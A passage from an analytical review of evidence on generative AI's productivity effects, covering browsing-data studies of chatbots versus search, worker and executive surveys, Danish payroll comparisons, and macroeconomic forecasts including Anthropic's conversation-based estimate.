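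where *η* (eta) describes how readily people do more of a task when it gets quicker. Browsing records can't determine *η*, so Blank and colleagues report the left-hand side and call it a "scaled" gain. Their preferred assumptions put *η* at about 0.838. Solving the equation with that value makes productive tasks about 500 times as efficient at the top of their range and 32 times at the bottom. Neither is believable as an average for homework, shopping and job applications. The likeliest explanation is that the estimated rise in leisure browsing, which drives the whole calculation, is much too large.

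The scaled figure of 76% to 176% also depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. It drops to between 1% and 2% if they assume a higher *η* and some improvement in leisure browsing, both within the range they consider. It therefore isn't directly comparable to the results of timed experiments, which measure something different.

The evidence is better on what people use ChatGPT for at home. Blank and colleagues found that in the half-hour periods when someone opened ChatGPT, people spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it. Google, education sites and the job site Indeed were unusually common in those periods. It is plausible that ChatGPT saves people time on such tasks and that some of this time goes to leisure. If so, people benefit even though national accounts leave out most unpaid work at home.

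### Do chatbots replace search or add to it?

Two studies of Comscore data seem to disagree about whether chatbots replace search. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (2025), Padilla, Lam and colleagues find that people search less after adopting a chatbot. In *Beyond Search* (2026), Gholami, Firullo and colleagues find that people mostly use chatbots alongside search. Both studies count people as adopters once they have used a chatbot in three consecutive weeks, and compare them with people who had not adopted one at the time.

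| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2,041, in the first year of chatbots | 4,394, between August 2023 and January 2024 |
| Searches after adoption | No clear change for about 20 weeks, then a fall of 21.7% | A brief rise, then a decline with very uncertain estimates |
| Time followed after adoption | More than 20 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Websites visited | 41.8% less traffic to the smallest sites | More different sites per week |

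The two results on searching are compatible, because Gholami and colleagues stopped following people eight weeks before the fall in searches that Padilla and colleagues found. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Padilla and colleagues think people spent the first 20 weeks learning which questions a chatbot could answer well. After that, Google searches containing question words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for the name of a known website held steady.

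Learning is a plausible explanation. Another is that people may take up a chatbot when they start a large project, such as planning a move. Their searches would rise with the project and fall when it ended, whether or not the chatbot replaced any of them. The late drop in searches also depends on the earliest users, since the data end in 2023 and only people who had adopted a chatbot by about that summer could be followed past week 20.

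Gholami and colleagues also draw on a browser extension that has recorded the browsing of 308 Chrome users since May 2025. Those who used chatbots did so in only about 8% of their browsing sessions, and in most of those sessions they also used a search engine. For the same person, sessions with both tools included about two more websites than sessions with search alone, after adjusting for session length. People probably use both tools when they have a harder question, so this doesn't show that chatbots make people explore more widely.

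People can use both tools in one session and still search less than they used to. Suppose someone used to do ten searches while planning a holiday, and now does seven and asks ChatGPT the other three questions. Gholami and colleagues would record a session that used both a chatbot and search, and Padilla and colleagues would record 30% fewer searches.

It is harder to explain how chatbots could cut all searches by a fifth if they appear in only 8% of sessions. But Padilla and colleagues studied regular users from the first year, while the 8% covers everyone in the later group who used a chatbot at all. Chatbots may also have replaced whole search sessions, or people may have asked some of their questions on a phone. The studies' findings on websites also seem to conflict, although both could be true if people visited more sites in the first 12 weeks and fewer small ones later.

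The studies disagree more sharply about total browsing. Padilla and colleagues find that it barely changed after people took up a chatbot, whereas Blank and colleagues' estimates imply that it rose about 3.5-fold. Padilla and colleagues count requests to load pages, while Blank and colleagues count time, so a long evening of streaming would add more to the second measure. Blank and colleagues also cover a later period. Even with these differences, the gap is another reason to doubt the size of their estimates.

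Gholami and colleagues also seem to contradict Agarwal and Sen's finding that AI Overviews reduce clicks. They find that sessions with an overview included more websites than sessions without one, even after adjusting for session length. But someone who does many searches is more likely to see at least one overview, and also has more reasons to open websites. Agarwal and Sen's random assignment avoids this problem, so their finding is much more reliable.

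Chatbots seem to replace some searches and also do work that search engines never did. Gholami and colleagues used a small language model and keyword rules to classify what people asked chatbots. In about a third of conversations, people asked the chatbot to write or create something. In two thirds, they wanted information. Most of these requests were for explanations, and about a quarter were for summaries. Only about 4% of them, or 3% of all conversations, were simple factual questions. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot nearly halved the time people needed to look up an astronaut, but people seldom use chatbots for questions like that.

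## Surveys of workers and executives, and payroll records

Browsing records only roughly indicate how much time chatbots save, so many researchers ask people instead. American workers who use AI say it saves them about 5% of their working hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving is about 2%. Yet most executives see no effect on productivity at their companies so far, and Danish payroll records show no effect on pay or hours.

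Most of these surveys ask about *generative AI*, which covers chatbots and other software that produces text, code or images.

### How much time American workers say they save

Since 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have regularly surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports their results for November 2024. The survey asked people who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it "to complete the same amount of work" that week.

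A third of these users said they saved an hour or less, and a fifth said they saved four hours or more. Their average reported saving was 5.4% of working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers was 1.4%, counting everyone else's saving as zero.

That figure had risen to 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. It was 2.1% in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which combines more than 40,000 responses from nine rounds of the survey.

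The growth in time savings seems to come mainly from more people using AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. If users work average hours, saving 2.2% of all workers' hours means saving about 5.5% of users' hours, hardly more than in 2024. The comparison is rough, partly because the economists revised their 2024 results after changing the order of the questions.

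It is still surprising that the time saved per user barely grew while the models improved so much. Newer users may rely on AI less, which would pull the average down. The survey would also miss growth among the heaviest users, because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours. Someone whose time saved grew from five hours a week to fifteen would give the same answer both times.

The workers' survey answers are at least plausible compared with the experimental results. In the second quarter of 2026, workers used AI during 6.3% of their hours and said it saved them 2.2% of their hours. Work that took 6.3 hours with AI would therefore have taken 8.5 hours without it, a saving of 26%. That is between the 17% that Chinese students saved by using a chatbot instead of Bing and the 40% that professionals saved on writing tasks with ChatGPT.

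The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), published in August, reports answers to nearly the same question from a survey in March. About 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 kinds of task, and 70% of those had used it in the past week. These recent users answered as follows:

| Extra time they would have needed without AI | Share of recent users |
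|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Less than an hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

Using the midpoint of each range, and six hours for "more than four," gives an average of about two hours a week. This is close to the St. Louis Fed's figure, even though the Census Bureau used a broader definition of AI that included, for example, voice recognition.

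*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) examines how unevenly AI's time savings are spread among workers. The researchers surveyed 38,375 American adults online for Northeastern University between 21 June and 11 August 2026, including 20,275 who had jobs. They asked how often people used AI for work and how many hours a week it saved them. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Only 9% of workers said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

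AI saved at least an hour a week for 59% of workers with a graduate degree but only 20% of those whose education ended with high school. The share was 74% in information technology and 20% in hospitality and other services.

These answers imply a larger total than the other surveys found. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week and another 24% save at least one, the average across all workers is at least 0.96 hours, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The average reported saving must be higher, since many people will have given more than the minimum. One likely reason for the difference is that Lazer and colleagues recorded large savings that the other surveys grouped as "more than four hours".

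But a total that depends on so few people is easy to distort. If one in three of the people who claimed to save eight hours a week, a full working day, really saved two, the minimum total would fall by almost a fifth. The sample also came from people who sign up for online surveys, not from a random draw of the population. Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population's age, education and other characteristics, but people who sign up may still use AI more than others of the same age and education.

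### Korean workers on time and output

Workers who save time do not necessarily produce more. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) of the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, asked about time and output separately. They surveyed 5,512 workers aged 15 to 64 online between 19 May and 17 June 2025. About 52% had used generative AI for work at some point, and 37.4% had used it in the past week.

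Participants chose their main tasks, such as coding or driving, from a list for their occupation. For each task, they said how AI had changed the time it took each week, for example by saving half an hour a day. They also estimated how much they now produced, with their output before AI set at 100, so 120 meant 20% more.

People who had used AI in the past week reported that it saved them 3.8% of their working time on average, or 1.4% when averaged over all workers. About half of them reported little or no change, a small group saved more than 20%, and a few said their work took longer. Problem-solving and data analysis had the largest saving (11.8%), followed by preparing teaching materials (9.8%). Handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer. On average, a single task accounted for about 70% of a user's total saving.

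People who reported saving more time did not report producing more. The correlation between the two answers was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

If people used every saved minute to produce more, output would rise by roughly one percentage point for each point of time saved. Saving 5% of their time would raise output by about 5%, and saving 10% would raise it by about 11%. Suh and Oh estimated the actual rise at 0.000 points per point of time saved, with a margin of error of about 0.32 either way. Taken at face value, this means no more than about a third of the saved time became extra output. They also made the comparison task by task, but the margin of error there is about 1.7 points either way, so that result is consistent with almost any relationship.

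Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as on-the-job leisure. A salaried employee with a fixed amount to do has little reason to do more and can use AI to do the same work with less effort. They estimate that the share of work hours AI users spent not working rose by 1.3 percentage points. People who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even after adjusting for changes in output.

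But a rise of 1.3 points is too small to account for most of the saved time. Suppose someone is at work for 40 hours a week and works for 34 of them. Saving 3.8% of those 34 hours would free 1.3 hours. If all of that became leisure, time not working would grow from 6 hours to 7.3, or from 15% of time at work to about 18%, which is more than twice the rise Suh and Oh found. Some people may have gone home earlier instead. The leisure figure is also indirect, because it is time at work minus working time, not people's own reports of how they spent the time they saved.

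### Leisure or inaccurate answers?

Guesswork could also produce a correlation near zero. Few people know how many minutes a task used to take them, and fewer could quantify their output. If the true correlation were 0.5, but two thirds of the variation in answers to each question came from guesswork, the measured correlation would be only about 0.17.

But for guesswork to hide a strong relationship, turning a true correlation of 0.5 into 0.008, it would have to account for more than 98% of the variation in the answers, or about 90% after allowing for chance in who took part. The answers seem more reliable than that, because both time saved and change in output predicted how people's job satisfaction had changed, and random numbers would not. People who like AI might give rosy answers to every question, which would explain the link with satisfaction, but it would also make time savings and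 output gains go together, and they didn't.

Other answers are harder to trust. More than a third of users (36.1%) said they produced less than before they had AI. About 40% of them said this was because they weren't used to the tools, which is believable for some. Others may have taken "individual output" to mean only what they produced themselves. Someone who now writes half of each report and leaves the rest to a chatbot could then report that their output had halved, even if they were finishing more reports.

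How the survey questions fit together is a bigger problem for the leisure explanation. Imagine two colleagues who each used to write ten reports in ten hours. With AI, Minji writes ten reports in eight hours, while Jun still works ten hours and writes 12.5. Both now write 25% more per hour. But if they answer by comparing their weekly hours, Minji will say she spends 20% less time and produces the same amount, while Jun will say he spends the same time and produces 25% more.

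In a company where everyone was like Minji or Jun, the correlation between time saved and extra output would be strongly negative, even though everyone's productivity had risen and many people were producing more. If the company also had people who gained nothing and people who gained a little of both, the correlation could easily be near zero. The average change in output would be a better guide to whether AI raised output, but Suh and Oh base their argument on the correlation.

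Some of the saved time probably became leisure, since the survey found a small rise in leisure and many employees get nothing extra for producing more. But the Korean answers don't show that most of it did.

### Where Danish workers put the time

Danish workers reported almost the opposite. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and the same number in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. The 2024 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces.

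Humlum and Vestergaard asked people how much time they saved on days when they used a chatbot: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or more than an hour. They then combined the answers with how often each person used a chatbot. For example, they counted a weekly user who chose the middle answer as saving 37.5 minutes on one working day in five, which averages 7.5 minutes per working day, or 1.6% of an eight-hour day.

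People who had ever used a chatbot at work saved 3.0% of their hours on average by this measure. Marketing staff saved the most (6.1%), followed by software developers (5.6%), while teachers saved only 0.7%. The average includes people who had tried a chatbot only a few times, so it would be higher for weekly users alone.

People were asked what they would do if a chatbot saved them time, not what they had done. Among those who had saved time, 85% said they would move it to other tasks and 29% said they would do more of the same task. Only 7% chose more breaks and 6% more leisure. (People could pick more than one answer.) Workers may also be reluctant to say in a government survey that they take longer breaks, even if their employer will never see the answer.

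Neither study tracked what people did with the time, so the studies can't show how much of it became leisure. Employers may claim more of it as AI spreads. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 66% of workers at places where almost everyone used AI said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% at places where only a few people used it. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because demanding employers may also push AI hardest.

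Some of the time saved goes into new work that AI creates. Among Danish chatbot users whose employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided them or any training, 8% had taken on new kinds of task because of chatbots. The share was about 17% where employers had taken such steps. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking chatbot output or making sure chatbot use followed the rules, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into how people worked. Other new tasks, such as using AI to write more social media posts, may have increased output.

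Chatbots can also create work for people who don't use them. A tenth of the teachers who had never used one had new AI-related work, mostly dealing with pupils' use of AI. When a pupil saves time by using a chatbot for homework, the teacher can spend extra time working out who wrote it, and a survey of chatbot users' time savings doesn't include the teacher's time.

### Pay and hours in the Danish records

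Humlum and Vestergaard linked each person's answers to tax records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more than that same group. Taken alone, these gaps would suggest that chatbots raise pay.

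But the users had earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's pay had changed since November 2022, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a chatbot user's monthly pay rose from 40,000 to 44,000 kroner while a non-user's rose from 36,700 to 40,370. The user still earns 9% more, but both got a 10% raise, so the estimated effect of the chatbot on pay is zero.

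The real estimates were also close to zero, for both earnings and recorded hours. Their main margins of error rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction, and the month-by-month estimates rule out one larger than 3%. An earlier version of the study gave a tighter limit of 1%, as FlowingData (2025) reported. There was also no detectable effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour on the days they used one.

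A time saving of 3% lets a worker do 3.1% more per hour. If pay had risen by the full amount, the increase would have exceeded the 2% limit. If employers had passed on a third of it, pay would have risen by about 1%, too small an increase to distinguish from zero in the study. The same applies to hours. The data are good evidence against a large average effect, but they do not rule out a small one.

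The results for heavy users narrow the possibilities further. Someone who uses a chatbot daily and saves more than an hour each time saves at least 12.5% of an eight-hour day, so passing on a quarter of the resulting productivity gain would raise pay by at least 3.6%. Fixed pay scales don't fully explain the lack of a raise either. Danish teachers' pay depends on central agreements, while nearly all software developers negotiate theirs individually or at their workplace. Neither group's earnings changed detectably, though the margins of error for single occupations are wide.

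Workers' survey answers match the payroll records. Of those who had used chatbots at work, 97.7% said it had made no difference to what they earned, including many who said they saved time. Exaggerated time savings might partly explain why these workers didn't report higher pay, but employers could also have kept the gain. Some people may have accepted unchanged pay because their work had become easier.

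The payroll records don't measure output, so they can't show which of these explanations is right. Recorded hours stay the same whether people take saved time as on-the-job leisure, put it into other tasks or never saved any. Company accounts would help, but Humlum and Vestergaard had them only up to 2022.

The method also cannot detect changes that affect everyone equally. If chatbots lowered the pay of users and non-users by the same amount, the difference between the two groups would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard think any such effect was small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of Danish working hours and earnings. The records end in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the coding agents that spread in 2025.

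The researchers repeated the comparison for workplaces. Total hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, and the researchers could again rule out effects above 2%. Jobs for people aged 22 to 25 declined in several of the 11 occupations, as they have in the United States, but no faster where employers encouraged chatbots.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers between November 2022 and December 2024. That figure probably overstates the effect of chatbots, because a new occupation often brings a raise and the comparison is with everyone who had a job, not with other people who switched. Switching may also lead people to take up chatbots, because newcomers to an occupation have more to learn. Too few users switched to noticeably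 change average earnings.

### Executives see little effect so far

Executives see their company's sales and staffing figures, which most workers don't. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about the past three years and the next three. According to the business news site People Matters, 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% had seen no effect on labour productivity and more than 90% had seen none on employment. Most of the executives used AI themselves, but on average for only an hour and a half a week.

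These answers are strong evidence against large gains, since an executive would notice if each worker produced 20% more, but much weaker evidence against gains of 1% or 2%. Sales per worker can easily change by more than that in a year because of prices, orders or staff turnover, so executives who report "no effect" may have missed a small one. Many companies may also have few of the workers who save a day a week.

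Yotzov and colleagues report that the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, while raising output by 0.8% and cutting employment by 0.7%. They therefore expected about half of the productivity gain to come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. Employees, however, expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5%. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, at 2.3%, followed by British executives at 1.9%, according to Altiorem's summary of the survey, *Firm data on AI*.

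The gain the executives forecast over three years is smaller than the time savings American workers already report. This may be partly because the survey included other countries, but even the American executives expected a gain only about as large as those savings. The executives doubt either that saved time will become output or that workers are saving as much as they say.

### Errors in both directions

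The table compares the surveys of workers. Figures with "about" or "at least" are calculations from the published answers.

| Survey | When people answered | Hours saved, AI users | Hours saved, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed | November 2024 | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Bick and colleagues | Second quarter of 2026 | about 5.5% | 2.2% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | about 5% | about 2% |
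| Lazer and colleagues | June to August 2026 | – | at least 2.4% |
| Suh and Oh | May and June 2025 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | November and December 2024 | 3.0% (anyone who had ever used a chatbot at work) | – |

The survey results are fairly close, but they could all be wrong, because if most people misjudge their time in the same direction, every survey will get a similar wrong answer. In a sample of 20,000 workers, random mistakes mostly cancel out, but the large sample doesn't reduce the error from a shared tendency to exaggerate.

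People probably exaggerate how much time AI saves them. The developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People may also count time saved on "Cadillac tasks", which they would never have done without AI. And Bick and colleagues' survey question doesn't let people answer that AI made them slower, whereas 3% of recent AI users in the Census Bureau's survey said it did.

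People may also forget to subtract the time they spend correcting AI output. In July 2026, the polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 1,103 American workers for Epoch AI, a research group. Two thirds of the AI output that people described needed no more than minor edits. Epoch AI's *one in five workers delegate work to ai* reports no consistent relationship between how much people edited and how much time they said they saved. More editing should reduce the time saved on the same task, so some people may be leaving it out of their estimates. Or people may edit most on long, difficult tasks, where AI saves more time to begin with.

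Self-reports can also be too low. People may not notice AI built into their usual software, or may forget the quick questions they ask a chatbot. Some may play down the time they save in case their employer gives them more to do. If AI improves a report without shortening the work, the benefit won't show up in an answer about hours saved. The "more than 4 hours" option also doesn't record how large the biggest savings are. Exaggeration seems the greater risk for the typical user, but this cap matters more for the few who save the most.

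### Without AI, but with what instead?

None of these surveys isolates the benefit of using AI over a search engine. The U.S. Census Bureau found that the most common use of AI was looking for information or technical help, at 37% of workers, and a search engine is the obvious alternative for that use. But respondents were asked only to imagine working without AI, and had to decide for themselves what they would have used instead.

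Someone who compares a chatbot with printed guidance will report a much larger time saving than someone who compares it with a search engine. Most people probably compare it with how they used to work, which for office workers usually included a search engine, but nobody checked this.

AI summaries in search results make the question even harder to answer. Someone imagining work without generative AI might picture Google with or without its AI Overviews. The Census Bureau's definition of AI also includes machine learning, which search engines have long used to rank results. A respondent who took the Bureau's question literally would have to imagine working without a modern search engine too.

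The Danish payroll comparison avoids this problem, because the people who didn't use chatbots still had search engines. But it measures pay and recorded hours, not how long tasks took. A survey could come closer to measuring that time by randomly splitting its respondents into two groups. One group would estimate how long last week's work would have taken with a search engine that showed only links, and the other how long it would have taken with no search engine. The difference between their answers would show how much of the reported saving people could have had from search alone.

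## From task savings to national productivity: the formula, the forecasts and the figures so far

American workers say that AI saves them about 2% of all working hours. The gain to the country depends on how much those hours are worth and what people do with them. Economists usually estimate this gain by multiplying a few numbers together. Depending on the numbers they use, the estimates range from less than 1% in total over ten years to almost 2% a year. American productivity growth has roughly doubled since before the pandemic, but economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, attribute little of the increase to AI.

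### The formula

If an economy spends $100 on production, including $5 on drafting contracts, and AI makes drafting 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same things for $99. Spending the spare dollar on more production raises output by about 1% without any more labour or capital, so total factor productivity (TFP) also rises by about 1%.

When AI affects several tasks, the savings add up:

TFP gain ≈ *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + …

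Here *s* is a task's share of the economy's costs, and *c* is the percentage fall in the cost of that task, after paying for the AI. The formula is a version of economist Charles Hulten's theorem, known as *Hulten's theorem*. It is convenient because it requires no information about a task's place in the economy beyond its share of costs.

Chatbot experiments measure saved labour, but most tasks also use capital, such as an office and a computer. If labour is 60% of a task's cost and AI saves half the labour, the task gets 30% cheaper. For labour savings, the formula therefore becomes:

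TFP gain ≈ share of work affected × labour saved on that work × labour's share of costs

The formula relies on three assumptions. One is that the changes are small. If someone who spends 5% of her week looking things up can now do it in half the time, and she looks up as much as before, she frees 2.5% of her week. If she instead keeps spending 5% of the week on it and looks up twice as much, a common way of modelling how tasks combine puts her gain at 5% × ln 2, or 3.5%. When AI cuts the time by only a tenth, the two figures are nearly the same, at 0.50% and 0.53%.

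The formula also assumes competitive markets, in which the cost of an hour's work roughly matches the value of what it produces. In practice, the cost can understate or overstate that value. An hour of a nurse's time may be worth far more than the wage if the hospital can't find enough nurses. An hour that an estate agent spends winning a client from a rival may be worth much less to the country than to the agent.

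Finally, people have to put the saved labour to equally valuable use. If half of the saved time goes into longer breaks, the gain in output is half as large. The Danish and Korean surveys could not establish how much of the saved time goes into breaks.

### A search-sized example

Suppose an office worker spends 2 hours of a 40-hour week looking things up, and a chatbot halves that time. The worker saves one hour, or 2.5% of working time. The two hours are hypothetical, but the 2023 experiments with search engines found that chatbots roughly halved the time.

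About 40% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs in a given week. If each of them saves 2.5% of their time and everyone else saves nothing, the saving across all workers is 0.4 × 2.5% = 1.0% of hours. With labour at 60% of costs, TFP rises by 0.6 × 1.0% = 0.6%. Output per hour rises by the full 1.0% once companies have added enough equipment to match the extra work.

This 0.6% gain comes only once. Spread over ten years, it adds 0.06 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Growth returns to its old rate when everyone who will use a chatbot for lookups is doing so.

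| Time saved on lookups | Workers who use a chatbot | Hours saved, all workers | One-off TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, as for the Chinese students | 40% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The last row shows the most that faster research could add. If workers typically spend two hours a week on research, even instant answers for all of them would produce a one-time TFP gain of only about 3%. Some workers spend much more time on research, and better answers could be worth more than faster ones. But a large national gain would have to come mostly from work that search engines never did, such as writing and programming.

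### Two forecasts from the same formula

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula to estimate that AI would add about 0.7% in total to American TFP over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much.

Both calculations split the share of work affected into the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, meaning tasks that AI could speed up considerably, and the share of those tasks on which using AI would be profitable. The table gives the inputs from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a comparison updated in November 2026. The last column, calculated from these inputs, shows what Acemoglu's result would have been if he had used Aghion and Bunel's value for that input alone.

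| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** | |

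The productivity forecasts depend most on the share of tasks exposed to AI, then on the share of those tasks for which using AI is profitable. Changing both would raise Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66% to 4.3%. The size of the time saving, which most of the experiments were designed to measure, matters much less.

The two exposure figures come from different methods. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study that went through job tasks and judged whether a language model could greatly cut the time they take. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study that started from the abilities a job requires. The 60% is probably too high, since plenty of work that requires good reading comprehension also requires being physically present. It is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. But the 20% is probably too low by now, because it reflects what people expected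 of language models in 2023. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months.

The figures for where AI is profitable come from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It found that at current costs, American companies would profit from using AI on only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that share fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel argue convincingly that it will rise as computing gets cheaper, reaching about 50% within the decade if the cost falls by 22% a year. Still, either figure is of limited use for chatbots, because an employee can open one straight away to look something up, whereas a company has to pay for a system before a camera can inspect its products.

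Both forecasts estimate the cost saving by averaging experimental results. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of the 40% that Noy and Zhang found for writing and the 14% that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found for customer support. Aghion and Bunel add the 56% from Peng and colleagues' programming experiment and use a later, higher figure for customer support. Both averages mix time savings with a rise in output per hour for customer support, but converting that rise to a time saving lowers Acemoglu's average only from 27% to 26%.

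A bigger weakness is that the forecasts use three experiments to represent every exposed task in the economy. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, came too late for either forecast to include. If the average saving were 17%, as in the comparison of ChatGPT with Bing, Acemoglu's result would be 0.4% and Aghion and Bunel's would be 2.9%.

Aghion and Bunel's own estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They also made an estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Electricity raised it in Europe by 1.3 points a year in the 1920s, and information technology raised it in the United States by 0.8 points around 2000. These examples show that gains of this size are possible, but not that AI will produce them.

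The MIT comparison includes a newer set of scenarios by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) for the six years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks, people use it in 20% of the cases where they could, and it cuts the cost in those cases by about a quarter. TFP then rises by 0.7% over the six years. In the extreme scenario, the three figures are 50%, 60% and a little over half, and TFP rises by 13.4%, or 2.1 points a year. The TFP gain is nearly 20 times that of the modest scenario, although each input is only two to three times as large. Merali extrapolates from the experiment on newer models to a gain of about 20% in a decade, but the trend in that experiment is too uncertain to support such a precise figure.

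All of these are estimates of how much cheaper AI makes existing work. Aghion and Bunel point out that AI could also speed up research, which would keep adding to growth for as long as it produced new ideas. They don't estimate how large this effect would be.

### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, has records of what people use a chatbot for, so it did not have to rely on three experiments. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) describes a calculation that covers hundreds of occupations:

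1. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would take a competent professional without AI, and how long it took the user with Claude.
2. The researchers matched the tasks to a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation.
3. Claude estimated how much of their time people in each occupation spend on each task.
4. The researchers weighted the time savings by these shares and by each occupation's share of national pay. Any task that did not appear in the conversations counted as a saving of zero.

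Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without it, and that using it cut that time by 80%. If the whole economy adopted AI over ten years and AI did not improve, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. Assuming labour makes up 60% of costs, total factor productivity (TFP) would grow by an extra 1.1% a year.

An 80% time saving means getting five times as much done per hour, which is far more than the experiments found. Anthropic acknowledges that the figure leaves out work people do after the conversation, such as checking and correcting. Claude also estimated the time without AI for a professional who had the right knowledge and tools, but many users may have had neither, and some would never have done the task without AI. Developing a curriculum, for example, supposedly took 11 minutes instead of four and a half hours, but a teacher without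 Claude might well have adapted last year's curriculum.

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks whose real duration was known. Claude's ranking of the tasks by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the true ranking, close to the developers' 0.50, even though Claude saw only a title and description for each task. But Claude tended to overestimate how long short tasks take, which would exaggerate AI's usefulness on them. The test also did not cover the time people spent working with Claude, which is needed to calculate how much time they saved.

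The calculation also uses logarithms, as in the case of the worker who looks up twice as much. An 80% saving counts as ln 5, or 1.61, whereas in Acemoglu's calculation it would count as 0.80. For the typical task in the conversations, using logarithms by itself doubles the contribution to the total. This amounts to assuming that people will find a use for much more of a task when it gets five times as fast.

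Two months later, in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) corrected the estimate for tasks that fail by multiplying each time saving by the success rate. They used Claude to judge whether tasks had succeeded in a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records from companies that build Claude into their own software. In the app, about two thirds of tasks succeeded. In the companies' software, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more.

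| Extra labour productivity growth per year | Claude app | Companies' software |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Corrected for failed tasks | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Corrected for failed tasks and bottlenecks | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

The last row assumes that output is limited by the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up. Under the opposite assumption, that workers can shift towards whatever AI does best, Appel and colleagues estimate 2.2 to 2.6 points before correcting for failures.

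Appel and colleagues probably correct too little for failed tasks. They multiply the time saving by the success rate, which treats a failure as saving nothing, when it wastes time. If a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with Claude and succeeds two times in three, their method gives a saving of 53%. But someone who redoes the task without Claude after a failure spends 12 + ⅓ × 60 = 32 minutes on average, a saving of 47%.

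The corrected estimates of 1.0 to 1.2 points for labour productivity correspond to 0.6 to 0.7 points for TFP, almost exactly Aghion and Bunel's figure. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because Anthropic's calculation uses much larger time savings and a different method of adding them up, and it assumes that every workplace adopts AI. But it also leaves out the large improvements in the models since November 2025.

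### The American record so far

US labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. The increase in growth is larger than Acemoglu's forecast could explain and roughly what optimists hoped for.

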